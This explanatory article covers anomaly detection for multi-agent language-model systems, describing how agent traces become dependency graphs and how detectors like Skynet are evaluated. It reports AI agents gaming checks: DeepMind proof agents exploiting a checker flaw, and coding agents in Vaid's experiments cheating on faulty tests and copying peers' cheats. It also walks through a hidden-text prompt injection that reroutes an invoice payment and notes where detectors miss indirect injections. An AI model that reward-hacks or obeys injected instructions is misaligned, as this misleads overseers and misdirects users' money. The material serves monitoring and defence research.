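# Workflow-level anomaly detection for multi-agent LLM systems using directed dependency graphs

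## Agents, workflows, traces and anomalies

Workflow-level anomaly detection monitors AI systems in which several language models work together on one task. The monitor turns a log of the models' actions into a directed graph of steps and their dependencies, and raises an alarm if that graph differs too much from the graphs of ordinary runs. It looks at the whole run because a single bad step near the start, such as a flawed plan or an instruction that an attacker planted in a document, can affect everything that follows.

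In this field, an agent is a language model that chooses actions, such as calling a tool or messaging another agent, to complete a task. A workflow, or run, is everything the agents do to carry out one user request. A step is one recorded event in the workflow (a plan, a tool call, a message, an error), and the trace is the log of these steps.

### Orchestrators and workers

In many multi-agent systems, an orchestrator, also called a planner or lead agent, splits the user's request into subtasks, hands them to worker agents and combines the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a working example. The lead agent draws up a plan and saves it to memory. It then creates subagents and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and the limits of its subtask. The subagents search in parallel and report back, and the lead agent decides whether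 another round is needed. Once it has enough information, a separate agent adds the citations.

Delegation can go wrong without any attacker. In early versions, the lead agent gave instructions as vague as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In other early runs, the system created 50 subagents for a simple query.

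*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also describes two other layouts, round-robin systems, where agents take turns in a fixed order, and systems where the orchestrator keeps plans and intermediate results in a ledger that the agents share. The layout affects how easily a monitor can detect and locate a fault. A round-robin system follows the same path every time, so a departure is fairly easy to notice and locate. An orchestrator chooses agents and their order during the run, so two good runs can look quite different, and one bad planning decision can mislead workers that each do their own job properly. With a shared ledger, a false entry may cause errors several rounds later.

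### What the two protocols carry

Agents use tools and communicate with each other, and two open standards now cover much of this traffic. As a rule of thumb, the A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for tools and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for other agents.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to outside programs called servers. According to its documentation (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server can offer tools (functions such as a database query), resources (data such as the contents of a file) and prompts (reusable templates). The application requests the server's list of tools, which gives a name, a plain-language description and an input schema for each one. When the model chooses a tool, the application sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, then adds the result to the model's conversation. Attackers exploit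 the fact that the model reads both the description and the result as text, whoever wrote them.

When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a new version in July 2026, it reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. That version dropped sessions, so each request now carries its own identifying details. If a server has to remember something between calls, the project advises developers to have a tool issue an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument. This helps with monitoring because the recorded arguments then show the link between the two calls.

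A2A covers work that one agent hands to another. Google published it in April 2025, and in August 2026 it joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, a home for open agent standards. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, boils the protocol down to four objects:

- an agent card, which lists what an agent can do and how to reach it
- a task, with an identifier and a state such as working, completed or failed
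- a message, which can hold text, files or structured data
- an artifact, meaning whatever the task produced

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that has to order an ingredient in a hurry. The agent deals with the suppliers' agents over A2A and reads the restaurant's own stock through MCP. Other protocols structure the checkout and prove that the buyer authorized the purchase.

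A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The client receives an agent card, a task identifier and a series of states, but learns nothing about the other agent's tools, memory or plan. A company's trace can therefore have a gap wherever work passed to an outside agent. *SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a workflow-level detector and handles this gap by assuming that outside agents must return evidence the company can verify.

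### An invoice assistant, with and without an attack

Take a company that pays its suppliers with a small multi-agent assistant. A planner acts as the orchestrator, and a reader agent and a payment agent work under it. One run has eight steps:

1. The planner makes a plan.
2. The planner delegates the invoice to the reader agent.
3. The reader agent fetches the invoice.
4. The reader agent returns a summary.
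5. The planner delegates the payment to the payment agent.
6. The payment agent looks up the vendor record.
7. The payment agent issues the payment.
8. The payment agent reports back.

Steps 3, 6 and 7 are tool calls, which could use MCP. Steps 2, 4, 5 and 8 are messages between agents, which could use A2A or the company's own format. In the benign run, the vendor's name and the amount due come from the summary, and the bank account comes from the vendor record.

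Now suppose the invoice contains a line of white text on a white background, telling the reader agent that the vendor has changed banks and giving a new account number. The reader agent copies the number into its summary, and the planner passes it along. The payment agent looks up the vendor record as usual, then sends the payment to the attacker's account.

This is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the system's prompt, and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result, as it does here. It works because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell which words it should obey. An attacker can also hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before it calls the tool.

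The attacked run has the same eight steps as the benign one, in the same order, with the same agents and tools. A summary that mentions a bank account is not unusual, since many invoices include one. The payment has a valid account number and the right amount. But the account number in step 7 comes from the invoice in step 3, when it should come from the vendor record in step 6. In a dependency graph, where nodes are steps and edges show which later step relied on which earlier one, the attack appears as an edge from the wrong source. A payment tool that compared every account number with the vendor record would stop this particular attack without a graph, but someone would have to think of that rule beforehand.

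The data needed to build such a graph often already exists. Zhang and colleagues use four kinds of record that agent platforms keep for debugging and compliance: plans and reasoning notes, tool calls with their inputs and outputs, messages between agents, and system events such as retries and timeouts.

They also cite a precedent from network security. By their account, early intrusion detectors judged each packet of data alone and missed attacks that only showed over a long session, so the field moved to flows, which group the packets passing between the same endpoints over a period. Other sources give other reasons for the change. Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026), in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, agree that some patterns of timing and size are invisible in a single packet, but they also point to encryption, which made packet contents unreadable.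 Sperotto, Schaffrath and colleagues (2010), in *An Overview of IP Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, attribute the change to speed, because inspecting every packet on a fast network is hard. Nguyen and Choi (2010), in *Network Anomaly Detection*, note that flow records leave out the packets' contents and reach the detector later, and that some products combine flow and packet data. The argument about patterns across packets applies best to agents, whose messages a company can usually read in full.

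### Learning from benign runs

A company has plenty of ordinary runs but few recorded attacks, and the next attack may resemble none of them, so one option is to train the detector on benign data alone. The designer fits a scoring function *S* to benign workflows. It gives each workflow graph *G* a number that is higher when *G* is less like the benign graphs. The detector flags *G* whenever *S(G)* exceeds a threshold *η*. To choose *η*, the designer scores the benign workflows and picks a value that only a small share of them exceed, say 1%.

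Zhang and colleagues built their detector, Skynet, in this way from 4,494 benign runs, with a threshold meant to flag fewer than 1% of benign runs. It flagged about 0.89% of 562 benign runs held out of training. Because the training data contains no attacks, the detector can in principle flag kinds of attack that nobody has recorded yet.

The 1% holds only while future benign work resembles the work in the collection. If the company in the example starts paying foreign suppliers and the payment agent begins calling a currency converter, false alarms may well increase until somebody retrains the detector or resets its threshold.

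### Recall, false positives, precision and ROC-AUC

Zhang and colleagues also ran Skynet on 808 anomalous workflows, which they pooled from three public benchmarks. Together with the 562 benign runs, their published percentages work out to these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous workflows | 722 | 86 | 808 |
| Benign workflows | 5 | 557 | 562 |

Recall is the share of real anomalies that the detector flags, here 722 of 808, or 89.4%. The false positive rate is the share of benign workflows that it wrongly flags, here 5 of 562, or 0.89%. The two numbers have to be read together, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Precision is the share of flagged workflows that are real anomalies, here 722 of 727, or 99.3%.

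That precision is high largely because the test set has more anomalies than benign runs. Suppose the invoice assistant handles 10,000 invoices a month and attackers have tampered with 10 of them. At the same recall and false positive rate, the detector would catch about 9 of the attacks and raise about 89 false alarms, so precision would drop to roughly 9%. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the mix of good and bad runs in this way, so they are better for estimating from a benchmark how the detector would perform in a workplace.

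All three measures depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more benign workflows. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random anomaly above a random benign workflow, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has a ROC-AUC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. For example, if two anomalies score 9 and 4, and three benign workflows score 5, 3 and 1, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector with a high ROC-AUC may still be unusable, because the area includes thresholds that nobody would choose, such as ones that flag half of all benign workflows.

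### Anomalous and harmful

The score measures how unusual a run is. The company wants to know whether the run did harm, and that is a different question.

Many unusual runs are harmless. Anthropic found that agents can start from the same point and take completely different valid paths, with one agent searching three sources and another ten. In the invoice assistant, the vendor database might time out, and the payment agent might need four attempts to get the record. That run would look odd next to the others but still pay the right account.

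Harmful runs can also look ordinary. If a thief altered the vendor record last week, the payment agent still takes the account from that record, as it should, and sends the money to the thief. Every step and dependency matches the benign run, so a score based on them can't distinguish the two runs.

Skynet's results show a milder version of this problem. On ATBench, a benchmark of unsafe agent runs, it caught 37 of 39 direct prompt injections but only 57 of 77 indirect ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that runs with indirect injections are among the most similar to benign workflows, and they recommend adding checks that read the content.

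The benchmarks label runs by whether an attack or a failure took place, regardless of whether the run looked unusual. The 808 "anomalous" workflows in the table are therefore attacked, unsafe or failed runs, and Skynet's recall is the share of them that were unusual enough to cross the threshold.

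## How one bad step spreads through a workflow

A language-model agent knows little about a task beyond the text it receives. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, write its behaviour as a function:

*r(t,i) = φ(p_i, q, R(t−1))*

The model, written *φ*, produces the response *r(t,i)* of agent *i* at time *t* from the agent's own prompt *p_i*, the user's query *q*, and *R(t−1)*, the responses its predecessors gave one time step earlier. If one of those earlier responses is false, the agent may produce a false result even if it does its own job perfectly, because nothing in the text it receives marks which parts are reliable. That text can also change what the agent tries to do, as in prompt injection.

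### Delegation, tool calls and data flow

Suppose a user asks the invoice assistant to pay the March invoice. The planner misreads the request and, in step 5, tells the payment agent to pay everything the company owes that vendor. The payment agent finds the right record, pays the sum in its instructions and reports success. It has followed its instructions correctly, but the company has overpaid. This kind of fault spreads through delegation and can occur without an attacker. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes many failures to small mismatches in how agents interpret a task, format their output or hand over work.

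A tool call can introduce a fault through its argument or its result. If the payment agent in step 6 enters the identifier of a similarly named vendor, the database returns a genuine record for the wrong company. The invoice with the hidden line is an example of a bad result.

A false value spreads through data flow to the later steps that use it. Suppose the reader agent misreads €1,850 as €8,150. The planner copies the figure into the payment task, the payment agent pays it, and the final report confirms it. A step can also depend on much earlier ones, as *When to Use Subagents* (2026) shows for one agent's run on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A monitor that compared each step only with the one before it would miss those dependencies.

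A single fault often spreads by more than one route. The attacker's account number entered through a tool result, moved into the summary as data, and reached the payment agent inside a delegated task.

Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, provides the best-known classification of such failures. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classification has 14 failure modes and a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect). *ProST* (2025), which uses the taxonomy to analyse its own agents' errors, gives its three groups as specification issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. The planner's misreading would probably count as a specification issue. Task verification also matters here because a missing or weak check lets a fault that began elsewhere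 continue.

### Shared memory and stale reads

Agents also leave text for one another in notes, ledgers and code libraries. If the reader agent saves the attacker's account number to a list of known vendors, next month's run can read it there, even though no message connects the two runs.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes something similar among agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a gap in the automatic checker and saved the trick as a breakthrough. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents that searched it for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

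Shared data can cause errors even when every entry is true. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, splits an agent's operation into reading, generating and writing. Generation takes seconds to minutes, and the data can change during that time. In Khan's constructed example, a flight agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a reservation. The user moves the trip to 21 June while the model is still generating, and the agent books the 14th. The same thing could happen to the invoice assistant if a vendor genuinely changed banks between steps 6 and 7. The payment would go to the old account, and the dependency graph would show the usual edge from the vendor record to the payment. Only a timestamp or version number would show that the record was out of date.

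Khan calls this stale generation and lists four other concurrency faults, including one in which an agent acts on a plan that another agent has since withdrawn. Khan says the NeurIPS taxonomy largely omits such faults because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared data. Nobody seems to know how common they are. Stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three test workloads, but Khan designed the two extremes to come out that way. At least one such fault exists in real software, since Khan reproduced a silent lost update, in which one write wipes out another, in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow.

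Khan adapted two long-standing database methods for preventing this. Checking before each write that nothing the agent read has changed added about 8% to token use on one workload. Locking the data while the agent works raised costs by up to 1.6 times with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How many steps one fault reaches

Suppose one step goes wrong, and every step that directly depends on a corrupted step inherits the fault with probability *p*. A step *k* links away is then corrupted with probability *p^k*. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of corrupted steps. For a chain of *n* dependent steps, that is

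*p + p² + … + p^n*

If each step feeds *b* others, there are *b^k* steps at distance *k*, and a graph with *d* levels gives

*bp + (bp)² + … + (bp)^d*

The table compares two graphs that each have 14 steps downstream of the fault. One is a chain. In the other, every step feeds two more, so its three levels have 2, 4 and 8 steps. In the last column, later agents correct half of the faults they would otherwise inherit.

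| Expected corrupted steps, out of 14 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.9, half corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.0 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Branching graph | 3.0 | 10.9 | 2.4 |

The branching graph does worse because most of its steps are close to the fault. In that graph, each level has more corrupted steps than the last when the product *bp* is above 1, and the fault fades out when *bp* is below 1. Correction with probability *c* reduces *p* to *p(1−c)*, which lowers *bp* from 1.8 to 0.9 in the last column.

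The position of a check also matters a lot. On the chain with *p* = 0.9, a single check that corrects 75% of faults at the first handoff reduces the expected damage from 6.9 steps to 1.7. The same check at the last step would reduce it only to 6.8, although it might still correct the final answer.

Real graphs also have steps that draw on several earlier ones. With two corrupted parents and *p* = 0.5, a step has a 75% chance of inheriting the fault if the parents act independently, but they often don't. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that workers can share one wrong source and all repeat its error, so a large majority in a vote may come from a single mistake.

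*p* also varies from link to link. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) studies a value-added-tax workflow with five subtasks, where one wrong classification can bias the agents' reasoning about jurisdiction, rate, exemption and who owes the tax. The paper uses independent errors as a reference point but doesn't assume that errors are independent.

Systems that split a task into a graph of subtasks assume that each output is reliable and depends on the other outputs only through its parent subtasks. Yao, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* that both assumptions often fail during a run. Their remedy, SeqCV, works through the subtasks in order and shows the agents every response it has verified so far. After each short stretch of text, it checks whether several different models support what the agent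 wrote. If they don't, it discards the text and breaks the subtask into smaller parts. Yao and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 30% over existing agent systems.

SeqCV would probably help less with the invoice, because it relies on knowledge that the models share, and training doesn't give any of them the vendor's bank account number. If every model is given the same doctored invoice, they may well all return the attacker's number.

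### Whether faults die out

Zhou and colleagues, whose main subject is a detector, also state that the number of agents with a false response never falls from one time step to the next:

*Σ h(t,i) ≥ Σ h(t−1,i)*

Here *h(t,i)* is 1 if agent *i*'s response at time *t* contains a hallucination, and 0 otherwise. They write the same inequality for errors that an attacker injects. They present it as an observation, without measurements.

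The inequality is about agents' current answers, which they can revise. A similar statement about a log of steps is trivially true, because a bad step stays in the log and the running total of bad steps can't go down.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a model that allows for this. Let *s_i(t)* be the probability that agent *i* holds a particular false claim at time *t*. Then

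*s_i(t+1) = (1−δ)·s_i(t) + (1−s_i(t))·[1 − Π(1 − β·s_j(t))]*

The product runs over the agents *j* whose output agent *i* reads, *β* is the chance that one such agent passes the claim on, and *δ* is the chance of recovery. A small error grows at first if *β·ρ(A) > δ*, where *ρ(A)* is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of which agents read which. For a planner that exchanges messages with four workers, *ρ(A)* is 2. For a graph without loops, such as a graph of steps, it is 0. The test doesn't work there because a fault can reach the end of a chain without multiplying.

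In Xie and colleagues' experiments, agents rarely recovered from the planted error. Fitted values of *δ* ran from 0 to 0.025, and in five of six popular agent frameworks every agent ended up with the error. The low recovery may partly reflect the setup, which weakens the apparent support for the inequality. The error was a plausible, outdated notice about a data source, and it was placed in the first agent's system-level instructions, which models would be expected to treat as reliable.

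In a separate test, bare false claims inserted as ordinary messages led to a corrupted result in fewer than 12% of runs in most settings, though one combination of framework and task reached 46.7%. When the claims were presented with false authority or urgency, the rate rose to 95% or more in most settings. The chance of inheriting a fault therefore depends heavily on how credible the fault looks.

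*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that many injected attacks fail. It tested attacks through prompts, tools and memory on agents arranged in chains, trees and stars. Without any defence, the attack success rate was between 23.3% and 56.3%.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong numbers in the output of the first agent in a four-agent chain that writes financial reports, then tracked how many remained at each stage. A researcher extracts figures, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the result without access to the sources. With no added checks, the share of planted errors still present at each stage was 96.8%, 92.2%, 65.9% and 60.7%.

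So the error count can fall, at least when a fault moves along a chain, but a lower count doesn't always mean the errors were corrected. Singh and Pawar report that 39.3% of errors in these runs were missing from the final reports, while the correction rate was only 26.6%. Some of the wrong numbers were probably just left out of the text, and conclusions based on them could have remained.

They then added a program that ran after every handoff, checked numbers against reference figures and passed corrections to the next agent. With these checks, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% when there was a single check at the end. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but their design exaggerates the difference, because the final check could flag an error but not correct it. The early checks also lowered the quality of the reports, from 4.16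 out of 5 with no checks to 3.93.

### How cheating spread among coding agents

An agent can inherit a false number. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents also pick up bad behaviour from each other.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, which meant correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests, so an honest agent either submitted correct code and failed or reported the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check had labelled each submission accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't.

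When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Whether a cheat was marked as accepted or rejected made a large difference, but many agents copied rejected cheats too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the file also cheated. A rejected step can therefore still corrupt later ones if other agents can read it.

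Most of these experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours from the previous round, and one planted agent cheated every time. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Copying doesn't explain all of the cheating. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and in another experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

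The spread was also fairly easy to slow. When the honest agents planted in the network posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating was at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, which is hard to reconcile with a count that never falls. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat was listed as accepted in the record. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

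Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. How often a first cheat arises in systems that companies run is still unknown.

### Hubs, peers and isolated workers

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations and six benchmarks, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. In an independent team, the workers never communicate, and an aggregator joins their results without comparing them. In a decentralized team, the agents debate with one another. A centralized team has an orchestrator, and a hybrid team adds some direct contact between workers.

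| Arrangement | Trace-level error amplification | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% |

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if *n* workers each fail with probability *p*, and the whole team fails when any of them does, the chance of failure is at most *np*. The teams behind the figure of 17.2 had at most four agents, so they could fail at most about four times as often as one agent. The figure therefore can't mean that a team fails 17 times as often.

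Kim and colleagues' amplification factor is instead an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces. By their count, teams failed at 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate. The amplification factor had no significant effect on success once they controlled for other measures of coordination, such as efficiency and overhead.

In one study, teams in which an orchestrator or the other agents reviewed the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while agents working independently made 4.6% more.

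An orchestrator can spread errors as well as catch them. Xie and colleagues planted the same kind of error at the hub and at a worker in two frameworks with a star layout. The error reached every agent in both frameworks when it started at the hub, but only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started at a worker. The planner is the hub in the invoice assistant, so the attacker's account number, which starts with a worker, spreads only if the planner passes it on.

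## Turning execution records into a dependency graph

To follow a fault through a run, a monitor needs a graph showing which steps relied on which others. Agent platforms produce logs, so someone has to write software that converts them into graphs. Most of this conversion is routine, but working out what each step relied on is hard, and the invoice attack is visible only in those dependencies.

### Records, nodes and edges

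Zhang and colleagues start from the plans, tool calls, messages and system events that platforms already log. The record of a tool call includes its status and the agent that made it. Messages include requests to take on a subtask, replies and shared files. System events include the decisions of a sandbox, a restricted environment that can block an action.

Each recorded step becomes one node. Its attributes are the role of the agent that acted, the type of action, the tool or address it used, and the status, such as success or error. Edges run from earlier steps to later ones and come in four types:

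- time order: one step came before another
- delegation: one agent handed a subtask to another
- data flow: a step used information that another step produced
- communication: a message passed from one agent to another

Each platform formats its records differently, so each needs a small converter, or adapter. Adapters can turn a conversation in AutoGen (Microsoft's framework for agents that talk to each other) and a series of A2A tasks into graphs with the same fields.

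A worker may delegate part of its own subtask, and the planner may not see those steps directly. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the agent that delegates work also collects the records of it. Suppose the payment agent asks a currency agent to convert an amount. The currency agent keeps its own records and returns them to the payment agent when it finishes. The payment agent adds them to its own and passes everything to the planner, which merges all the records into one graph for the run. One drawback is that the planner gets the details of a nested subtask only after it has ended.

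To be merged, all the records need the same run identifier, and each step needs a unique step identifier. When workers run in parallel, the order of their steps in the merged log depends partly on chance differences in timing, so a time edge between two subagents that searched at the same moment only means that one finished first.

### The invoice run as a graph

The table shows the benign run of the invoice assistant as eight nodes. It omits the status, which is "success" for every step, and the time edges, which connect each step to the next.

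| Step | Role | Action | Tool | Delegation or communication edge from | Data-flow edges from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Plan | – | – | – |
| 2 | Planner | Delegate | – | – | 1 (the plan) |
| 3 | Reader agent | Tool call | Fetch invoice | 2 (delegation) | 2 (which invoice) |
| 4 | Reader agent | Reply | – | – | 3 (invoice text) |
| 5 | Planner | Delegate | – | 4 (communication) | 1 (the plan), 4 (vendor, amount) |
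| 6 | Payment agent | Tool call | Look up vendor | 5 (delegation) | 5 (vendor) |
| 7 | Payment agent | Tool call | Issue payment | – | 5 (amount), 6 (account number) |
| 8 | Payment agent | Reply | – | – | 7 (confirmation) |

The graph has seven time edges, two delegation edges, one communication edge and nine data-flow edges. Step 8 is a message to the planner, but it has no outgoing edge because the log ends there.

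In the attacked run, the nodes and their attributes stay the same. Step 7 takes the account number from the planner's instructions in step 5 instead of from the vendor record the payment agent has just looked up, so the data-flow edge from step 6 to step 7 disappears. No new edge appears, because step 5 already had an edge to step 7 for the amount. The attacked graph has eight data-flow edges, and its longest data-flow chain has six edges instead of seven.

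That small difference is much easier to see if each data-flow edge is labeled with the value it carried, because the graph then shows an account number arriving from step 5. Without those labels, the wrong source shows up only as a missing edge.

### Steps or agents as nodes

Some detectors use agents as nodes. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) sets out a general representation of agent runs and treats the agent-level graph as a simplified version of the step-level one. The simplified graph merges all of an agent's steps into a single node and keeps the links between agents.

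The invoice assistant's graph shrinks from eight nodes to three: the planner, the reader agent, and the payment agent. The planner exchanges messages with each of the other two, and there are no other links. The attacked run produces the same graph, because the vendor lookup and the payment are now inside one node.

Agent graphs are still useful because they stay small however long the run is, and they make it easy to notice when a worker contacts an agent for the first time. They also contain the loops that Xie and colleagues' growth test requires, since the planner sends out work and receives replies.

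GUARDIAN, a detector by Zhou and colleagues, tracks agents over successive time steps. According to Zhao, its graph has only one type of node and one type of edge, so it doesn't distinguish delegating a task from passing on a fact.

Zhao's graph has four kinds of node: agents, decisions, tool calls and resources. A resource is something outside the agents that steps read or write, such as a file or a database row. Each resource node records the resource's version, so the graph could show a stale read if the log included version numbers.

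### Order without reliance

Time, delegation and communication edges cost almost nothing, because the log already lists the steps in order and names the sender and receiver of each message. It doesn't state what a step relied on. Zhao therefore puts two layers of edges on the same nodes and defines a run as

*G = (V, E_X, E_D, τ, t, σ)*

Here *V* is the set of nodes, *τ* gives each node's type, and *t* gives its time. The execution layer *E_X* records which agent produced each step and how control moved from one step to the next. The dependency layer *E_D* records which earlier node each step relied on, and *σ* gives each dependency edge a grade. A dependency edge from *u* to *v* can exist only if *t(u) < t(v)*.

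Programmers have used dependency graphs to analyse software since the 1980s. These graphs are easier to build for software than for agents, because a line of code names the variables it reads. An agent reads several pages of text and writes a reply that any sentence in those pages might have influenced.

The grade states how the designer knows about an edge:

- Observed: the trace itself contains the access, as when a coding agent edits a named file.
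- Declared: the developer has added logging for reads and writes that the ordinary trace leaves out.
- Inferred: the log contains no record of access, so the designer adds edges under a stated assumption.

In the invoice assistant, an edge from step 6 to step 7 would be observed if the account number in the payment call matched the one that the vendor lookup returned. It would be declared if the developer made the payment agent log the source of each argument. It would be inferred if the designer assumed that a payment uses the most recent lookup.

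As Zhao points out, even an observed edge shows only that two steps had access to the same thing, not that the later step relied on it. The later step may have ignored what it found, as the payment agent did with the vendor record in the attacked run.

Zhao built dependency layers for six public collections of agent runs, which cover database tasks, coding and web browsing. All the edges have the observed grade, but the logs differ, so Zhao used three rules to decide which earlier step each edge starts from. The table shows these rules applied to the account number in step 7, assuming that vendor records and payments are in separate systems.

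| Rule | Where Zhao used it | Source of the edge in the benign run | Source in the attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link each important write to every earlier database read | tau-bench (database tasks) | Step 6 | Step 6 |
| Link each access to the latest earlier access to the same resource | Coding and web collections | None | None |
| Link each step to the latest earlier step that produced an identifier it uses | tau2-bench (database tasks) | Step 6 | Step 5 |

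Only the identifier rule separates the two runs. The first rule draws too many edges by design, because tau-bench logs don't record which earlier read each write relied on. It would connect the payment to the vendor record even though the agent ignored that record.

The identifier rule can miss a value that an agent has reformatted, such as €1,850 written as 185,000 cents. It also misses influence that leaves nothing to match, as when an agent skips an approval because of a hidden instruction. If the invoice and the vendor record contain the same account number, the rule selects whichever came later, although the log doesn't record which one the agent used.

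Nobody knows how often these rules are right, because, as Zhao notes, no large collection of agent runs has reliable labels for what each step relied on. The rules also find no dependency edges in 18% of runs in tau-bench and 12% of runs in SWE-agent, one of the coding collections.

Zhang and colleagues include data-flow edges in their schema, but they don't give a rule for finding these edges when they describe how they build the graph. This makes it harder to judge how much real dependency information their detector receives.

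### If every step used everything before it

When a log has no record of access, the weakest assumption available is what Zhao calls full history, in which each step used every earlier step. It isn't absurd, since an agent's prompt often contains the whole conversation so far. Step 2 then has one incoming edge, step 3 has two, and step *n* has *n* − 1. The total is

*1 + 2 + … + (n−1) = n(n−1)/2*

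For the eight steps of the invoice run, that makes 28 edges. The attacked run and every other eight-step run also have 28, and the longest chain in a run of *n* steps always has *n* − 1 edges. The dependency layer therefore contains no information beyond the number of steps.

Zhao measures how close a graph is to this extreme with a saturation ratio, which divides the number of dependency edges by *n(n−1)/2*. The ratio is 1 under full history, which Zhao had to assume for 126 runs from Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs. In the six collections with observed edges, the median ratios ranged from 0.001 to 0.018. The nine data-flow edges of the invoice run give a ratio of 0.32, which is high mainly because the run is so short.

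A low ratio doesn't guarantee a useful graph. If each step depends only on the one before it, the ratio is *2/n*, which is tiny for a long run, but the number of steps again determines the whole graph. The number of observed edges also tends to rise with the number of steps, with correlations of up to 0.96. A detector that seems to learn from dependencies may therefore only be using run size, so Zhao's prediction experiments compare the two.

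A designer can narrow full history by linking each step only to the earlier steps that were in its agent's prompt. Suppose each agent in the invoice assistant has a separate conversation. The payment agent then sees the planner's instructions and the vendor record, but not the invoice or the plan. The narrower rule reduces the 28 edges to 13. Those 13 are still the same in both runs, because the payment agent in the attacked run had both account numbers in its prompt.

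### What tracing tools record

Many companies already collect traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for monitoring software. A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation's name, start and end times, and attributes. According to OpenTelemetry's *Overview*, each span also stores its parent's identifier and can link to other causally related spans.

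OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides standard names for what agents do, such as `invoke_agent` for starting an agent, `execute_tool` for a tool call and `chat` for a call to a model. The attributes include the agent's name and version, a conversation identifier and the type of any error. A simplified trace of the invoice assistant might look like this:

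- `invoke_agent` planner
  - `chat` (makes the plan)
  - `invoke_agent` reader
    - `execute_tool` fetch invoice
    - `chat` (writes the summary)
  - `invoke_agent` payment
    - `execute_tool` look up vendor
    - `execute_tool` issue payment
    - `chat` (writes the report)

The nesting supplies the delegation edges. A parent identifier records which operation started another, but a dependency edge must record whose output an operation used. The attacked run produces the same tree as the normal one, in which the vendor lookup and the payment are both children of the payment agent and nothing connects them.

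The agent conventions have no attribute for recording which earlier step's output an agent used. Links between spans could record this, but someone would have to work out each dependency and add the link.

A monitor could look for matching values if it had the contents of the calls, but traces usually omit them by default. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that prompts and replies are the most valuable data for debugging and the most sensitive. OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording them optional, and tool arguments and results go into the trace only if the company's privacy policy allows it. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends storing the contents elsewhere, under separate access controls, and keeping a reference on the span.

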